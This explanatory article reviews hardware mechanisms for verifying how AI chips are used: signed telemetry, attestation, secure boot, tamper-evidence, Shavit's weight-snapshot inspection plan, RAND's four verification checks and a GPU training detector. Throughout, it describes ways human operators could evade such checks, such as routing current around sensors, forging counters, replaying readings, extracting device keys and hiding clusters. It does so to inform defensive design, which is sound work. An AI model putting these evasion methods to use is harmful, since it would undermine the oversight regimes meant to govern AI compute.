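# Trustworthy telemetry from AI chips: the hardware guarantees that compute governance assumes

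## What a chip must guarantee before its reports can be trusted

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the hardware needed to build and run it. Large AI models run on specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, which developers install by the thousand in data centres. Enforcing a law or treaty that limits how these chips are used requires some way to find out what they are doing. Many proposals would get that information from the chips themselves, or from devices attached to them, through telemetry, which means readings of a chip's activity such as its power draw, memory use and data transfer.

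The operator, the party that owns or runs the chips, may want their readings to be false. The verifier, the party that must decide whether the operator is following the rules, may be a regulator, a treaty body or a rival state, and may never see the hardware. Policy papers often overlook this problem. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that they invoke metering and attestation on chips without addressing whether engineers can build these mechanisms, how soon, and which attackers they could resist.

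### Why rules count computation, and why a count is not enough

Training creates a model. The chip runs the model on an example (the forward pass), then works backwards through it to calculate how each of the model's weights, its internal numbers, should change (the backward pass). Inference uses a finished model, for instance to answer a question, and needs only the forward pass. According to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), the backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Training on a given amount of text therefore takes roughly three times as much computation as running the finished model over it.

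Regulators measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on non-integer numbers. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on the developer of a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report runs above 10^26 FLOP from October 2023 until its revocation in January 2025. Ansari gives the usual reasons for regulating computation rather than data or algorithms: large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, governments can deny a buyer the chips, and the operations can be counted. But both the European and American rules relied on counts that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical check.

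A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second would need more than three centuries to reach 10^25 operations. Ten thousand such chips at full speed would take about twelve days, and each would contribute only 10^21. A verifier therefore has to add up readings from the whole cluster over weeks. The total will be too low if some chips are undeclared or if counters reset every night, even if every reading is accurate.

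A correct total of a chip's operations does not show what the computation was for. A busy inference service can perform as many operations as a large training run, so enforcing a rule that restricts training but permits inference requires a way to tell them apart. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) therefore distinguishes compute accounting, which adds up a chip's activity, from workload classification, which sorts a chip's jobs, or workloads, into kinds such as AI and non-AI.

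Both are possible tasks for a hardware-enabled mechanism, a function built into or attached to a chip that reports on or limits the chip's use. O'Gara and colleagues define the category broadly, including network cards and switches as well as AI chips. Some mechanisms may need only new firmware, the low-level software that controls a device, on hardware already in service. Similar mechanisms are common. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites the iPhone, where on-chip functions block unauthorised applications, and multiplayer games that rely on a security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating.

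The games come closest to the governance case because in both, the suspect is the person holding the machine. O'Gara and colleagues observe that much of chip security was developed to protect a user's secrets from outsiders. A monitoring mechanism must instead withstand attacks by the user, who may have a laboratory and a large budget. CNAS cautions that commercial versions of the technology are not usually designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

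### One reading, from the chip to the verdict

Suppose an operator has promised not to train on a certain chip but does so anyway. The chip draws 650 watts, and the operator wants the verifier to believe it draws 250, which would be plausible for a lightly loaded inference server.

A sensor measures the current flowing into the chip. The reading is correct only if the sensor measures all of the current and stays calibrated. An operator who routes some of the current around the sensor gets a low reading even though the sensor is working properly.

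Cheating is far easier at the next step, when firmware collects the number and passes it on. The activity counters in today's chips exist to help programmers find faults and tune performance, so users can reset them. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports that on current commercial GPUs a privileged host can reset, forge or suppress the counters. The host is the computer that contains the GPU, and "privileged" means that whoever controls it has administrator rights, as the owner of a data centre does. Such an operator can change 650 to 250 with a few lines of software, without touching the wiring.

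O'Gara and colleagues call for secure meters, which are activity counters that the chip's user cannot reset or rewrite. A cumulative total must also survive a loss of power, or the operator could erase the record of a month of training by cutting the power. Flash memory keeps its contents without power, but it is too slow to record every arithmetic operation as it happens, and frequent writing wears it out. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the chip save its total at intervals, perhaps hourly, and that a capacitor store enough charge to save the last value when the power fails.

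Next the chip digitally signs the reading and sends it out, probably over a network the operator runs. On the way, somebody may alter the reading, replace it with one from a neighbouring chip that really is serving customers, or replay one from last week.

Whatever readings arrive go into a classifier, software that estimates whether training produced them. If the verifier runs the classifier on its own computer, it needs to protect only that computer, but it must receive detailed telemetry, and operators have reasons to object to sharing it. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* that chip monitoring could also be used for unreasonable surveillance of legitimate users. Running the classifier on the operator's premises keeps the telemetry there, but it also lets the operator install a version that labels everything as inference or raise the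 threshold for reporting training. Interference at any of these points can hide training even if the original reading of 650 watts was accurate.

Rahman and Tajdari, who built a classifier of this kind, make its usefulness conditional on three assumptions about the hardware and software around it:

- *Tamper-resistant telemetry*: the operator cannot switch off, reset or alter the readings between the sensor and the point where the chip signs them, at least within a stated attacker budget.
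- *An authenticated telemetry channel*: the verifier can check that each reading came from a particular chip, is unaltered and is fresh.
- *A secure classifier*: the operator cannot replace or alter the detecting software, including its code, parameters and thresholds.

These assumptions depend on some of the same protections. Tamper-resistant telemetry needs firmware that the operator cannot replace and a physical barrier around the sensor and its wiring. The channel needs a signing key that the operator cannot copy. A classifier on the operator's premises needs a controlled start-up process and a statement, signed with the same key, that the right software is running. An operator who extracts the key can therefore forge both the readings and the evidence that the classifier is genuine.

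### Signatures, nonces, secure boot and attestation

A digital signature uses a pair of keys, which are long, mathematically related numbers. The private key is kept secret and produces signatures, which anyone can check with the public key. If a chip signs the message "650 watts" and somebody changes it to "250 watts" in transit, the check fails, and nobody can produce a valid signature for the new message without the private key.

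Each chip needs a device key to sign its telemetry. This is a secret signing key held only inside that chip. A verifier can then detect a reading substituted from another chip, because it carries the other chip's signature. O'Gara and colleagues advise that the chip generate the key pair itself, because a key that a factory creates elsewhere and copies in has existed outside the chip. The public key goes into a registry, where the verifier can match it to an ownership record. This all fails if the owner manages to read the private key, because another machine with a copy can produce signatures that no verifier can distinguish from the real chip's.

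A public key in a registry might belong to a program on a laptop rather than a chip. The usual remedy is a certificate from the manufacturer confirming that the matching private key exists only inside the device's hardware. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), an Internet Engineering Task Force document on remote checks of computers, calls such a statement an endorsement.

The verifier then has to trust the manufacturer, which is hard for a state whose rival is home to the chip designer. Checking a finished chip against its design is also difficult. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) evaluates the existing countermeasures against sabotage in design and production and concludes that no single technique gives enough protection. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) suggests open-source designs, and imaging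 to compare chips with those designs, as steps towards a chip that people can trust without trusting its maker.

A signature stays valid as the reading it covers ages, so an operator could record a month of authentic readings during inference and resend them during training. To prevent this, the verifier sends a nonce, an unpredictable random value, which the chip includes in the message it signs. Earlier recordings cannot contain the new nonce. But Birkholz and colleagues point out that the nonce shows only that the chip signed after the verifier sent it, not when the chip took the reading. An operator who controls the firmware can store an old reading and have the chip sign it with a new nonce. Freshness therefore depends partly on protecting readings before the chip signs them. A trustworthy clock would allow signed timestamps, but many secure processing areas on today's chips have no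 clock of their own and would have to get the time from outside.

Secure boot is a start-up process in which the chip runs only system software that an approved party has signed. The first code to run sits in memory that nobody can rewrite. It checks the signature on the next program and starts that program only if the check succeeds, and the next program can do the same for its successor. The approved party is normally the chip's vendor, whose firmware, as Monfared and colleagues note, is closed to outside readers. Approved software may still contain mistakes. CNAS proposes a security module that would block the chip from operating unless its firmware is up to date, so that an operator could not keep an old version in order to exploit a known flaw.

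Secure boot acts inside the chip, so a distant verifier cannot see whether it has worked. Attestation tells the verifier through a signed statement from the chip about which hardware, firmware and settings it is running. Birkholz and colleagues describe how a device can build this statement in layers. Each program measures the next before starting it, in effect taking a fingerprint of the code, and stores or signs the result so that the later program cannot change it. The verifier compares the measurements with the values it expects. Current AI chips can already produce such statements, but with limits that matter a good deal for governance.

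None of these techniques guarantees that a reading is accurate. A signature establishes who sent a reading and that nobody has changed it since, but the reading's accuracy depends on the sensor, its wiring and the firmware that reads it. If an operator routes current around the sensor, a chip drawing 650 watts can report 250, with a valid signature over a fresh nonce, from approved firmware that an attestation correctly describes. Birkholz and colleagues treat the reliable collection of facts about a device as a separate requirement from the protection of those facts in transit. O'Gara and colleagues make the same point about the small cryptographic modules that hold signing keys. If someone has corrupted a module's input, its output is untrustworthy even if the module processed that input correctly.

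### What counts as tampering, and for whom

The remaining foundation is physical protection. Someone who owns a chip can open it in a laboratory and measure its power use or emissions for traces of the key while it is signing. They can also try to alter the finished chip's circuits with a focused ion beam, which removes and deposits material at microscopic scale. O'Gara and colleagues say the equipment for such work is getting cheaper. They distinguish four kinds of protection, whose names are easy to confuse.

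| Term | Meaning in O'Gara and colleagues | Example: the chip's power sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-proof | Tampering is impossible within the capabilities and budget of any relevant attacker | No party that worries the verifier can falsify the reading |
| Tamper-resistant | Tampering costs more than some relevant attackers can afford, but not all | A small company cannot falsify the reading; a state laboratory perhaps can |
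| Tamper-evident | Tampering remains possible, but an inspector can notice it quickly and cheaply | A broken seal shows that someone has reached the sensor |
| Tamper-respondent | The device reacts to tampering that it detects | The chip erases its device key, and valid signed readings stop |

Under these definitions, even "tamper-proof" is relative to a list of attackers, and "tamper-resistant" means that some relevant attackers will succeed. The phrase "tamper-resistant telemetry" therefore means little until someone specifies the attacker's budget. Protection that is ample for a regulator watching a start-up may be worthless in a treaty between great powers. Experience with other devices helps only partly, because much of the research on tampering concerns smart cards and small controllers that use little power, whereas an AI chip draws hundreds of watts and any enclosure around it has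 to let the heat out.

CNAS proposes three settings for attackers, which O'Gara and colleagues adopt. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very anxious not to be discovered. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid being caught. In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend very large sums and do not care who finds out. CNAS notes that an attacker may simply be a company trying to get around a regulation, so the term does not imply an enemy state.

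An attacker's fear of discovery matters as much as the cost of the attack. A tamper-evident seal can deter a covert attacker if somebody inspects it, and CNAS considers tamper-evidence possibly sufficient where occasional physical inspections can take place. Ansari likewise argues that chips should be held to a standard of tamper-evidence, as in international nuclear inspections, rather than made unbreakable. A seal does not stop an attacker who tampers openly, but it may still be adequate in a system that only reports, because the verifier can tell from a broken seal or a sudden loss of reports that the operator has stopped cooperating. A warning after the event is much less useful when the mechanism is meant to limit what the chip can do.

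A customer who rents chips from a cloud company has less power to falsify their reports than the company that owns them. Rahman and Tajdari describe a cloud tenant who controls the programs that run on a rented GPU but not the host's operating system or the hardware. The tenant can disguise training as something else, or split a run among several providers so that each sees only a part below the reporting threshold. The tenant cannot rewrite the counters, because the cloud company reads them on its own machines. As long as the verifier trusts the cloud company, ordinary telemetry may be enough, and detection depends on how well the classifier recognizes disguised training.

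The owner of the chips can attempt the same disguises and also has access to every other link in the chain: the host, the firmware, the network, the wiring and the chip itself. Monfared and colleagues sort cases by whether the host and the GPU can be trusted, and treat the case where neither can as the hardest. A regulator facing a determined owner is in roughly that position. One company can also hold both roles. A cloud provider that polices its tenants on a government's behalf is also an operator when it trains its own models, and it could then falsify the same counters it reads on its tenants' jobs.

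## What verification plans for AI agreements ask of the chip

A national regulator can search a suspected company's offices and question its staff, but a government that suspects a rival state needs that state's consent to do either. Proposals for international AI agreements have to account for this. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals. Seven would send inspectors into data centres, and four would also have the chips report on their own work. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Haydn Belfield suggests that the countries producing the most advanced chips could require security features in all of them as part of a non-proliferation agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten expect reliable automated checks to make monitoring cheaper and governments more willing to accept it.

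Two plans are detailed enough to show what the chips would have to record and what could go wrong.

### Shavit's plan: copies of the model in memory

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) looked for a way to confirm that nobody had used many AI chips for a training run that broke agreed rules. The rules might cap the total computation, forbid certain training data or limit what the finished model can do. Shavit assumed that the chips' operator would gain from cheating but would cheat only if it could still appear compliant.

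Most of these rules concern the model or its training data, which an activity counter does not record. Shavit therefore proposes that the chip record the model itself. A large model has too many weights to fit in one chip's memory, so each chip in a cluster holds a portion, called a shard. Training changes the shard at every step. A different run is so unlikely to produce the same values that a copy of the shard can serve as a fingerprint of the training that produced it.

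At random moments, the firmware briefly pauses the chip and sends a copy of the shard to the host computer, where the operator stores it. The firmware also calculates a hash of the shard, a short string that nobody can feasibly reproduce from different data. The chip can keep the hash in permanent memory that only the firmware can write to. Alternatively, it can sign the hash with its device key, send it to a server that the verifier trusts, and wait for an acknowledgement before resuming work.

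The operator keeps the weights at this stage but cannot later present a different set, because the hash would not match. The timing of the copies has to be random, since an operator who knew the schedule could load a harmless model just before each one.

A single shard means little by itself, so the operator must also keep a transcript of each training run, containing the settings, the training data in order, and copies of all the weights saved at intervals. To check the transcript, the verifier repeats the training from one saved copy, using the recorded data, and sees whether the result comes close to the next saved copy. An exact match is unlikely because of small variations in how hardware calculates. The verifier repeats only a few stretches, since repeating everything would take as much computation as the original run. The check runs in an isolated cluster that both sides trust, so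 that the verifier learns the outcome without seeing the data.

The transcript check is the least finished part of the plan. It adapts a technique called proof of learning, which was designed to establish who trained a model. Other researchers have since found ways to fake transcripts that pass the original test. Shavit's version has to withstand a stronger cheat, who knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than the training cost. Some tricks are easy to block. For example, an operator could claim that a snapshot shows the random values from which training starts, and so that no training had yet taken place. Shavit would require every run to start from values that a known generator produces from a short seed, so that the verifier can check them.

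### Why the plan needs inspectors, and how many

The log depends on the firmware that produces it, so the chip must run only signed firmware, and chipmakers must sign only versions that keep the log. Versions without logging may already carry valid signatures, so the chip must also refuse to go back to them. An operator might wait until just before an inspection to install the logging version, so the chip may need to attest remotely, well before then, that it has been updated. The chip's serial number must be unalterable, and its keys must withstand side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from a chip's power use or emissions.

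Shavit did not expect these protections to hold against a well-resourced operator with unlimited access to the hardware. Inspectors would therefore examine a random sample of chips, either in the data centre or at a neutral site. They would confirm each chip's serial number, which also shows that the operator has not secretly resold it, then read its hashes and check the logging mechanism for physical damage. A chip that took part in a forbidden run should either hold an incriminating hash or show signs that someone stopped it from recording one.

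The number of inspections follows from a short calculation. Suppose that a fraction q of all the chips would give the run away on inspection. One randomly chosen chip fails to do so with probability 1 − q, and s chips all fail with probability of about (1 − q)^s. For a probability p of catching at least one, the verifier needs

s ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q).

This is Shavit's formula for a run that lasts one monitoring period. The fraction q is the share of chips the run uses, multiplied by the chance that each of them recorded at least one snapshot during that period.

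Shavit considers an example with ten million chips worldwide, each performing 3 × 10^15 operations per second, and a forbidden run of about 10^25 FLOP. Such a run would occupy roughly 1,300 chips for 30 days, or about one in 7,900. If each chip records a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of those 1,300 will record at least one during the run. To have a 90% chance of finding a chip with such a snapshot, inspectors would have to examine about 19,000 chips a month, or 232,000 a year. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check a thousand chips a year, so the work would require 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

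That comparison makes the plan look practical, but the estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. The sample grows in proportion to the number of chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten, using data from the research group Epoch AI, put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. The sample also grows as the limit on training compute falls. One of the treaty proposals they compare would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which on Shavit's other assumptions would require about 2,300 inspectors. Shavit also promises detection only for runs of at least twice the permitted size, because a snapshot from early in a run shows a model that is still within the limit.

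The plan would also have to leave a fraction of the chips without logging until somebody finds a straightforward way to tell whether a chip is training a neural network. Shavit knew of none, and companies and universities use the same hardware for other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. In the meantime, the verifier could draw conclusions only about the chips with logging.

### Four claims to check, and the weakest decides

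Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, begin with the claims a verifier has to test and then ask which techniques could test them. Their working paper for RAND, an American research organisation, covers activities that occupy thousands of high-end chips for several months. Operators would declare, confidentially, which large clusters they own and what they run on them. If four claims are true, no large violation can have taken place:

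- The declared jobs took place as declared (subgoal 1.A).
- Those jobs follow the rules, for example because a model has passed the required tests (1.B).
- The declared clusters did no other large jobs (2.A).
- There are no undeclared clusters large enough to matter (2.B).

An operator who wants to cheat has to defeat only one of these checks, and will choose the one most likely to miss the violation. Baker and colleagues conclude that the regime therefore detects cheating about as often as its weakest check does. If a verifier would notice 95% of false declarations but only 20% of hidden clusters, a rational cheat builds a hidden cluster and succeeds four times in five, and better attestation would not change those odds. The rule is approximate because an operator might also split the undeclared work between a known cluster and a hidden one.

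Signed reports from chips can serve the first three checks. For the fourth, which concerns hidden clusters, Baker and colleagues suggest tracking chips from the factory onwards, or using chips that block forbidden work wherever they are. They also describe five other layers of verification that do not depend on the chip's features: two kinds of device outside the chip, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence services. Each layer is meant to cover all four checks, so that the regime still works if one layer fails.

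### Certificates that are genuine, and certificates that are missing

The on-chip layer has two firm requirements. The first is secure boot that is at least tamper-evident. Baker and colleagues apply this to software as well as hardware, so on chips that let their owner switch secure boot off, doing so must leave a trace. The second is a private key that the operator cannot read or overwrite without leaving evidence.

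A chip with both could issue workload certificates, which are signed statements of how it produced a result. A certificate might tie a trained model to particular code and data, or a piece of generated text to a particular model and prompt. When loading a job, the operator would declare whether it was training or inference and where in memory the weights and data would be. Secure boot ensures that the system software is present, and that software would check the declaration against what the chip did. This check is hard to design because an operator could disguise forbidden weights as harmless output. Baker and colleagues list identifying models and data despite such disguises as an open research question.

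A verifier who wants to know what a cluster did not do needs a complete set of records. A valid signature shows that a certificate is authentic, but it does not stop an operator with ten certificates from handing over only nine. The three guarantees that Rahman and Tajdari assume for their training detector do not fully rule out such omissions. Every reading that arrives may come from the right chip, unaltered and fresh, even if the operator has deleted the one that records the forbidden run.

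Baker and colleagues offer several ways to check that an operator has handed over every certificate. The chip could keep a count of its certificates in storage that only the trusted software can change. The verifier would request the count with a nonce, and if the count were ten but the operator had handed over nine, the verifier would know that one was missing. Alternatively, the chip could hold the certificates in ordinary memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. The verifier would give the chip a password at start-up and ask for it back later to confirm that nobody had cut the power in between.

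Compute accounting could also reveal missing certificates. Each certificate would include the chip-hours its job took, and the verifier would compare the sum with what the cluster could have supplied. A thousand chips running for 30 days provide 720,000 chip-hours. If the certificates cover only 500,000, the operator has to explain the rest. This works only if the verifier knows how many chips there are and roughly how long they were running, so undetected chips would undermine this check too. Finally, chips could lose some of their functions unless the verifier confirmed receipt of their certificates, which would turn reporting into a form of licensing.

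The approved firmware must also have been running the whole time, because an operator could otherwise run it only for the verifier's checks and use other software in between. Baker and colleagues suggest a counter that advances with every clock cycle the chip spends without approved firmware, or attestation requests that come at random times and must be answered quickly. They also consider an operator who connects compliant chips to altered ones that keep no records. To prevent this, each chip could require proof that its neighbours were running the required software.

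### Why Baker and colleagues doubt the chip

Features on the chip can directly access its code and data, while every other layer relies on inference from outside measurements or from people. Baker and colleagues still consider the on-chip layer's security problems the most severe of any they examine. One reason is that hardware security features in commercial chips have a mixed record, and researchers have repeatedly broken them. Their other reasons would apply even if that record improved.

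The chip's designer may answer to the government whose compliance is in question. The designer approves the firmware and may also be able to learn the device keys. Shavit raised the possibility that a chipmaker and an operator could together create firmware with a hidden way to disable the log.

Attestation does not solve this, because in secure boot the firmware attests to itself. If the first program to run is malicious, it could report a clean measurement of its own code. To rule that out, the verifier might have to strip chips down layer by layer and use a microscope to scan the memory that holds this program. This destroys the chips, so the verifier can inspect only a sample.

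Because the same chip runs the AI workload and reports on it, stronger protection for the reporting functions can also make the chip slower or delay its release. One hardware expert told Baker and colleagues that it was very difficult to persuade chip companies to give up performance for security. A separate monitoring device would avoid much of this trade-off, since its makers could design it for security alone.

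The last difficulty is that some flaws cannot be fixed once a chip is made. Updates can correct some faulty firmware, but the first start-up code is often in memory that nobody can rewrite, and a flaw in the circuits stays there for the life of the chip. Baker and colleagues illustrate the cost of replacement by multiplying 4 million chips, about the number of data-centre GPUs that Nvidia shipped in 2023 by one estimate, by $30,000 each, which gives $120 billion. At the same price, replacing the 20.2 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count would cost about $600 billion. Not every chip would need replacing, but these illustrations show why a verifier would want to know about a flaw before a treaty came to depend on the chips that have it.

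Baker and colleagues conclude that without a major effort, on-chip mechanisms will probably contain irreparable flaws that let operators bypass them. They leave open the possibility that existing features may prove secure enough, and that a regime could start with other methods and add better chips later. A later paper, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), avoids the problem by addressing subgoals 1.A and 2.A of their framework with a method that does not require a processor both sides trust.

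### What is ready and what is not

Ansari reaches a similar conclusion in a wider survey, which sorts 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use, from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and rates how well each suits domestic regulation, bilateral agreements, a multilateral treaty or self-regulation by industry. Its central finding is that the mechanisms most needed for treaties are also the least mature. On-chip metering, proof of training and hardware off-switches all suit a treaty well, but the survey classes all three as "requires R&D", meaning that they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes.

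The survey also gives a deadline for this work. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms could build the necessary hardware security in 18 months to 4 years, and Ansari allows 4 more years for enough of the new chips to enter service. Work that began in 2026 would therefore put enough of these chips into service between about 2031 and 2034. Governments can impose features on every advanced chip only while a handful of companies make them. That leverage has eroded by about 2032 in Ansari's pessimistic scenario and by about 2036 in the optimistic one. These dates are rough, and all the readiness ratings are one author's reading of published work.

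Ansari's tables also list physical inspection, power monitoring and chip registries as strong fits for a treaty, which further weakens the headline claim. Inspections are possible now, power monitoring can already detect large clusters, and registries need engineering but no new science. The mismatch mainly concerns mechanisms that rely on the chip to report or restrict its own activity. A treaty that relied on inspectors could start sooner but would be more intrusive. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that most of the methods they review need years of research, and that greater physical access can often replace the missing technology.

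### Is evidence of tampering enough?

Chips may not need to be impregnable if inspectors are coming anyway. Ansari bases the case for a tamper-evident standard on what different attackers can do. Commercial firms would mostly attack software, by modifying firmware or disguising workloads. Well-funded groups outside government could use side-channel attacks to recover keys, or disturb a chip's voltage at the moment it checks a licence. States have laboratories that can open a chip and edit its circuits, but Ansari thinks it economically implausible that even a state would do this to thousands of chips one by one. Protection would therefore have to make cheating cost companies and private groups more than compliance, and ensure that a state's tampering leaves evidence.

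The claim about cost is plausible but untested, and Ansari doesn't estimate the cost of altering a single chip. Shavit's example run needs only about 1,300 chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes chips that stop working without a licence, treats well-funded groups, such as a clandestine $1 billion project, as the main threat. That budget would be more than $700,000 for each of the 1,300 chips, though much of it would go on buying and powering them.

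The argument from sampling is stronger because it holds even if tampering is cheap. An operator who alters every chip in a run leaves 1,300 pieces of evidence, and inspectors need to find and recognise only one. If they overlooked the damage half the time, they would have to inspect about twice as many chips for the same chance of detecting the tampering.

Inspections may miss an operator who recovers a chip's device key by measuring emissions from outside, since this may not damage the chip. Shavit argues for inspections on the grounds that *most* hardware attacks, though not all, cause damage that would be nearly impossible to hide. With the key, another computer could sign reports that appear to come from the chip, and Scher and Thiergart warn that the operator could fake the chip's location this way. The key therefore needs protection that prevents extraction, even if the rest of the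 chip only has to show signs of interference.

Tampering before delivery is even harder to notice, because an inspector compares a chip with its original condition, which in this case already includes the tampering. Ansari considers pre-delivery tampering the more serious threat from states, since one change to a design or at the factory can affect an entire production run. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which adds guidance on AI hardware to existing US security controls, likewise warns that an attacker who can modify a chip during manufacturing can install backdoors that bypass all other security mechanisms. Baker and colleagues would scan a random sample of chips and compare the circuits with the declared design. They would also check the design itself for backdoors, which requires the designer to disclose at least the relevant parts.

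Inspectors also have to know where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden clusters to fail before the monitoring of known ones does. Satellites can find most sites with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia data-centre GPU, because such a site draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. Smaller sites look much more like ordinary buildings, and inspectors cannot rule out a deliberately concealed site equivalent to 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Even a site at the low end of that range could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in under two weeks.

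A tamper-evident seal gives no warning if inspectors don't know about the building it is in. A registry can help inspectors detect hidden chips that were once declared, because the operator will be unable to produce them when asked. It does not help with chips that were never registered, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million chips are unaccounted for.

Evidence of tampering can also come too late. In Shavit's example, the verifier may learn of a violation a month after training has finished, and by then the operator can copy the model without anyone noticing. Shavit proposes setting the detection threshold well below the real limit and sampling continuously, which requires more inspections. Chips that are supposed to block forbidden work need more than a seal, so *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* has the more ambitious aim of withstanding a state that openly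 tries to unlock chips it holds.

Tamper evidence is therefore a reasonable standard for reports from registered chips that inspectors can reach, if the key resists extraction and somebody checks the manufacturing separately. CNAS sees full tamper-proofing as a later step that would reduce the need for inspections.

### Which guarantee each rule needs

Some rules require much more of the chip than others. To show that a particular model produced a particular answer, an operator needs only one authentic certificate, regardless of what else the chip did that day. To verify a prohibition, the verifier has to account for everything the chips did. Baker and colleagues note that a regime can skip some of the four checks if it only has to confirm narrower claims.

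Baker and colleagues consider workload classification from general measurements such as power draw a useful supplement, but too coarse to complete any of their four checks alone. It may distinguish training from inference, but it cannot identify the data used to train a model. Scher and Thiergart think such classification would be difficult against a state trying to evade it, though perhaps feasible if the verifier had temporary access to the operator's code and could collect correctly labelled examples.

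| Proposed rule | Discussed by | Reading the verifier needs | Guarantee behind the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training run above a set amount of computation | Shavit | Operations or chip-hours from every chip, added up over the whole run | Counters that the operator cannot reset, and a way to notice missing reports |
| No large training run in a known data centre | Scher and Thiergart | Power, memory and network measurements for a classifier | Tamper-resistant telemetry, an authenticated channel and a secure classifier |
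| No training on prohibited data, such as code for cyberattacks | Shavit | Hashes of the weights at random moments, with a matching transcript | Logging firmware that the operator cannot replace, and protected storage or a device key for the hashes |
| Regular tests of frontier models for dangerous capabilities | Baker and colleagues | Test results tied to the model actually in use | Certificates signed with a protected key, and test software that the operator cannot alter |
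| Safety filters on widely deployed models | Baker and colleagues | Records of what goes into and comes out of the model | Authentic, fresh records with none left out |
| A halt to further training of a model that poses unmanageable risks | Baker and colleagues | An account of all large jobs on all known chips | Complete certificates, and approved firmware that was running throughout |
| Public disclosure of every frontier model | Baker and colleagues | A list of all large training runs | Complete certificates, plus a separate way to find hidden clusters |
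| Access for other countries to a particular model | Baker and colleagues | Proof that this model produced a given answer | A protected device key and a nonce; a complete record is unnecessary |

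## A training detector that reads chip telemetry

Shavit's plan had to leave some chips without logging because in 2023 nobody had a straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training a neural network. In June 2026 Rahman and Tajdari published a training detector that uses only readings Nvidia GPUs already provide. They tested it against deliberately disguised training. Their results suggest that recognising training is becoming the easier part of the problem, and that a working system would depend mainly on whether the readings are authentic.

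### Nine counters, read once a second

The readings come from the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), software that reports a GPU's condition to its host. Rahman and Tajdari sample nine counters once a second: how busy the processor and the memory each are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, the clock speeds of the processor and the memory, and the data sent and received over the link to the host. Every Nvidia GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016 has these counters, and reading them does not measurably slow the chip. More detailed monitoring can slow it greatly. WAVE, an earlier system for identifying inference workloads, relies on a debugging tool that, by Rahman and Tajdari's account, adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time. The nine counters also contain no weights, training data or user queries, which weakens one of the operator's objections to sharing them.

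To give the detector examples, Rahman and Tajdari did 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, ranging from a laptop card to Nvidia's B200 data-centre chip. Of these, 867 were training runs, including 421 that were disguised in some way. Another 352 were inference, and the remaining 185 were idle GPUs or non-AI work such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering.

Training on a token (a word or part of a word) takes roughly three times as much energy as running the model on it, because training adds a backward pass. Suppose a chip serving a model uses one joule per token. At 600 watts it can serve 600 tokens a second or train on 200. The power sensor reads 600 watts either way, and the verifier does not know how many tokens the chip processed, so it cannot observe the ratio directly. The ratio still limits what an evader can achieve, since a chip that trains while drawing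 a modest 250 watts gets through only about 83 tokens a second. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that an evader can move the energy use around or train less, but cannot avoid using energy to update the weights.

They also checked whether a simpler measure, the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic, would be enough. In 101 of 286 set-ups that involved no training, this ratio fell within the range typical of training. The detector therefore relies heavily on how the readings change over time.

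The detector cuts the readings into overlapping 30-second windows and reduces each window to 166 numbers, such as the average power, how much the power varied and how regularly its rises and falls repeated. These numbers go into a random forest of 400 decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on the numbers, built from a different random sample of the examples, and the forest combines the trees' results into a probability that the chip was training. For practical use, Rahman and Tajdari split the decision between two forests, one that separates AI from other work and another that separates training from inference. The second forest receives no absolute levels of power or memory use, so its result cannot depend on how much power a particular chip draws.

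### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar chips

The forest correctly classified 98.2% of all windows in the collection. The test windows always came from runs it had not been fitted on, although it had usually been fitted on other runs of the same kind. It correctly flagged 98.9% of the windows recorded during AI training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. Accuracy was almost the same with windows of only 5 seconds.

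A regulator will eventually encounter a chip released after it built its detector. To simulate this, Rahman and Tajdari built the forest from eight of the nine GPU models and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each model. Accuracy was 100% for every model except the B200, for which it was 99.4% or 99.8% (the paper's text and table differ). Varied examples were essential, because a forest built from a single consumer card was often right less than half the time on data-centre chips. A separate workshop paper, *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, supports the idea that training has a recognisable pattern. Its detector learned from power readings of training runs from only the Llama family of models, and still recognised training runs of the Qwen family, which a different company develops.

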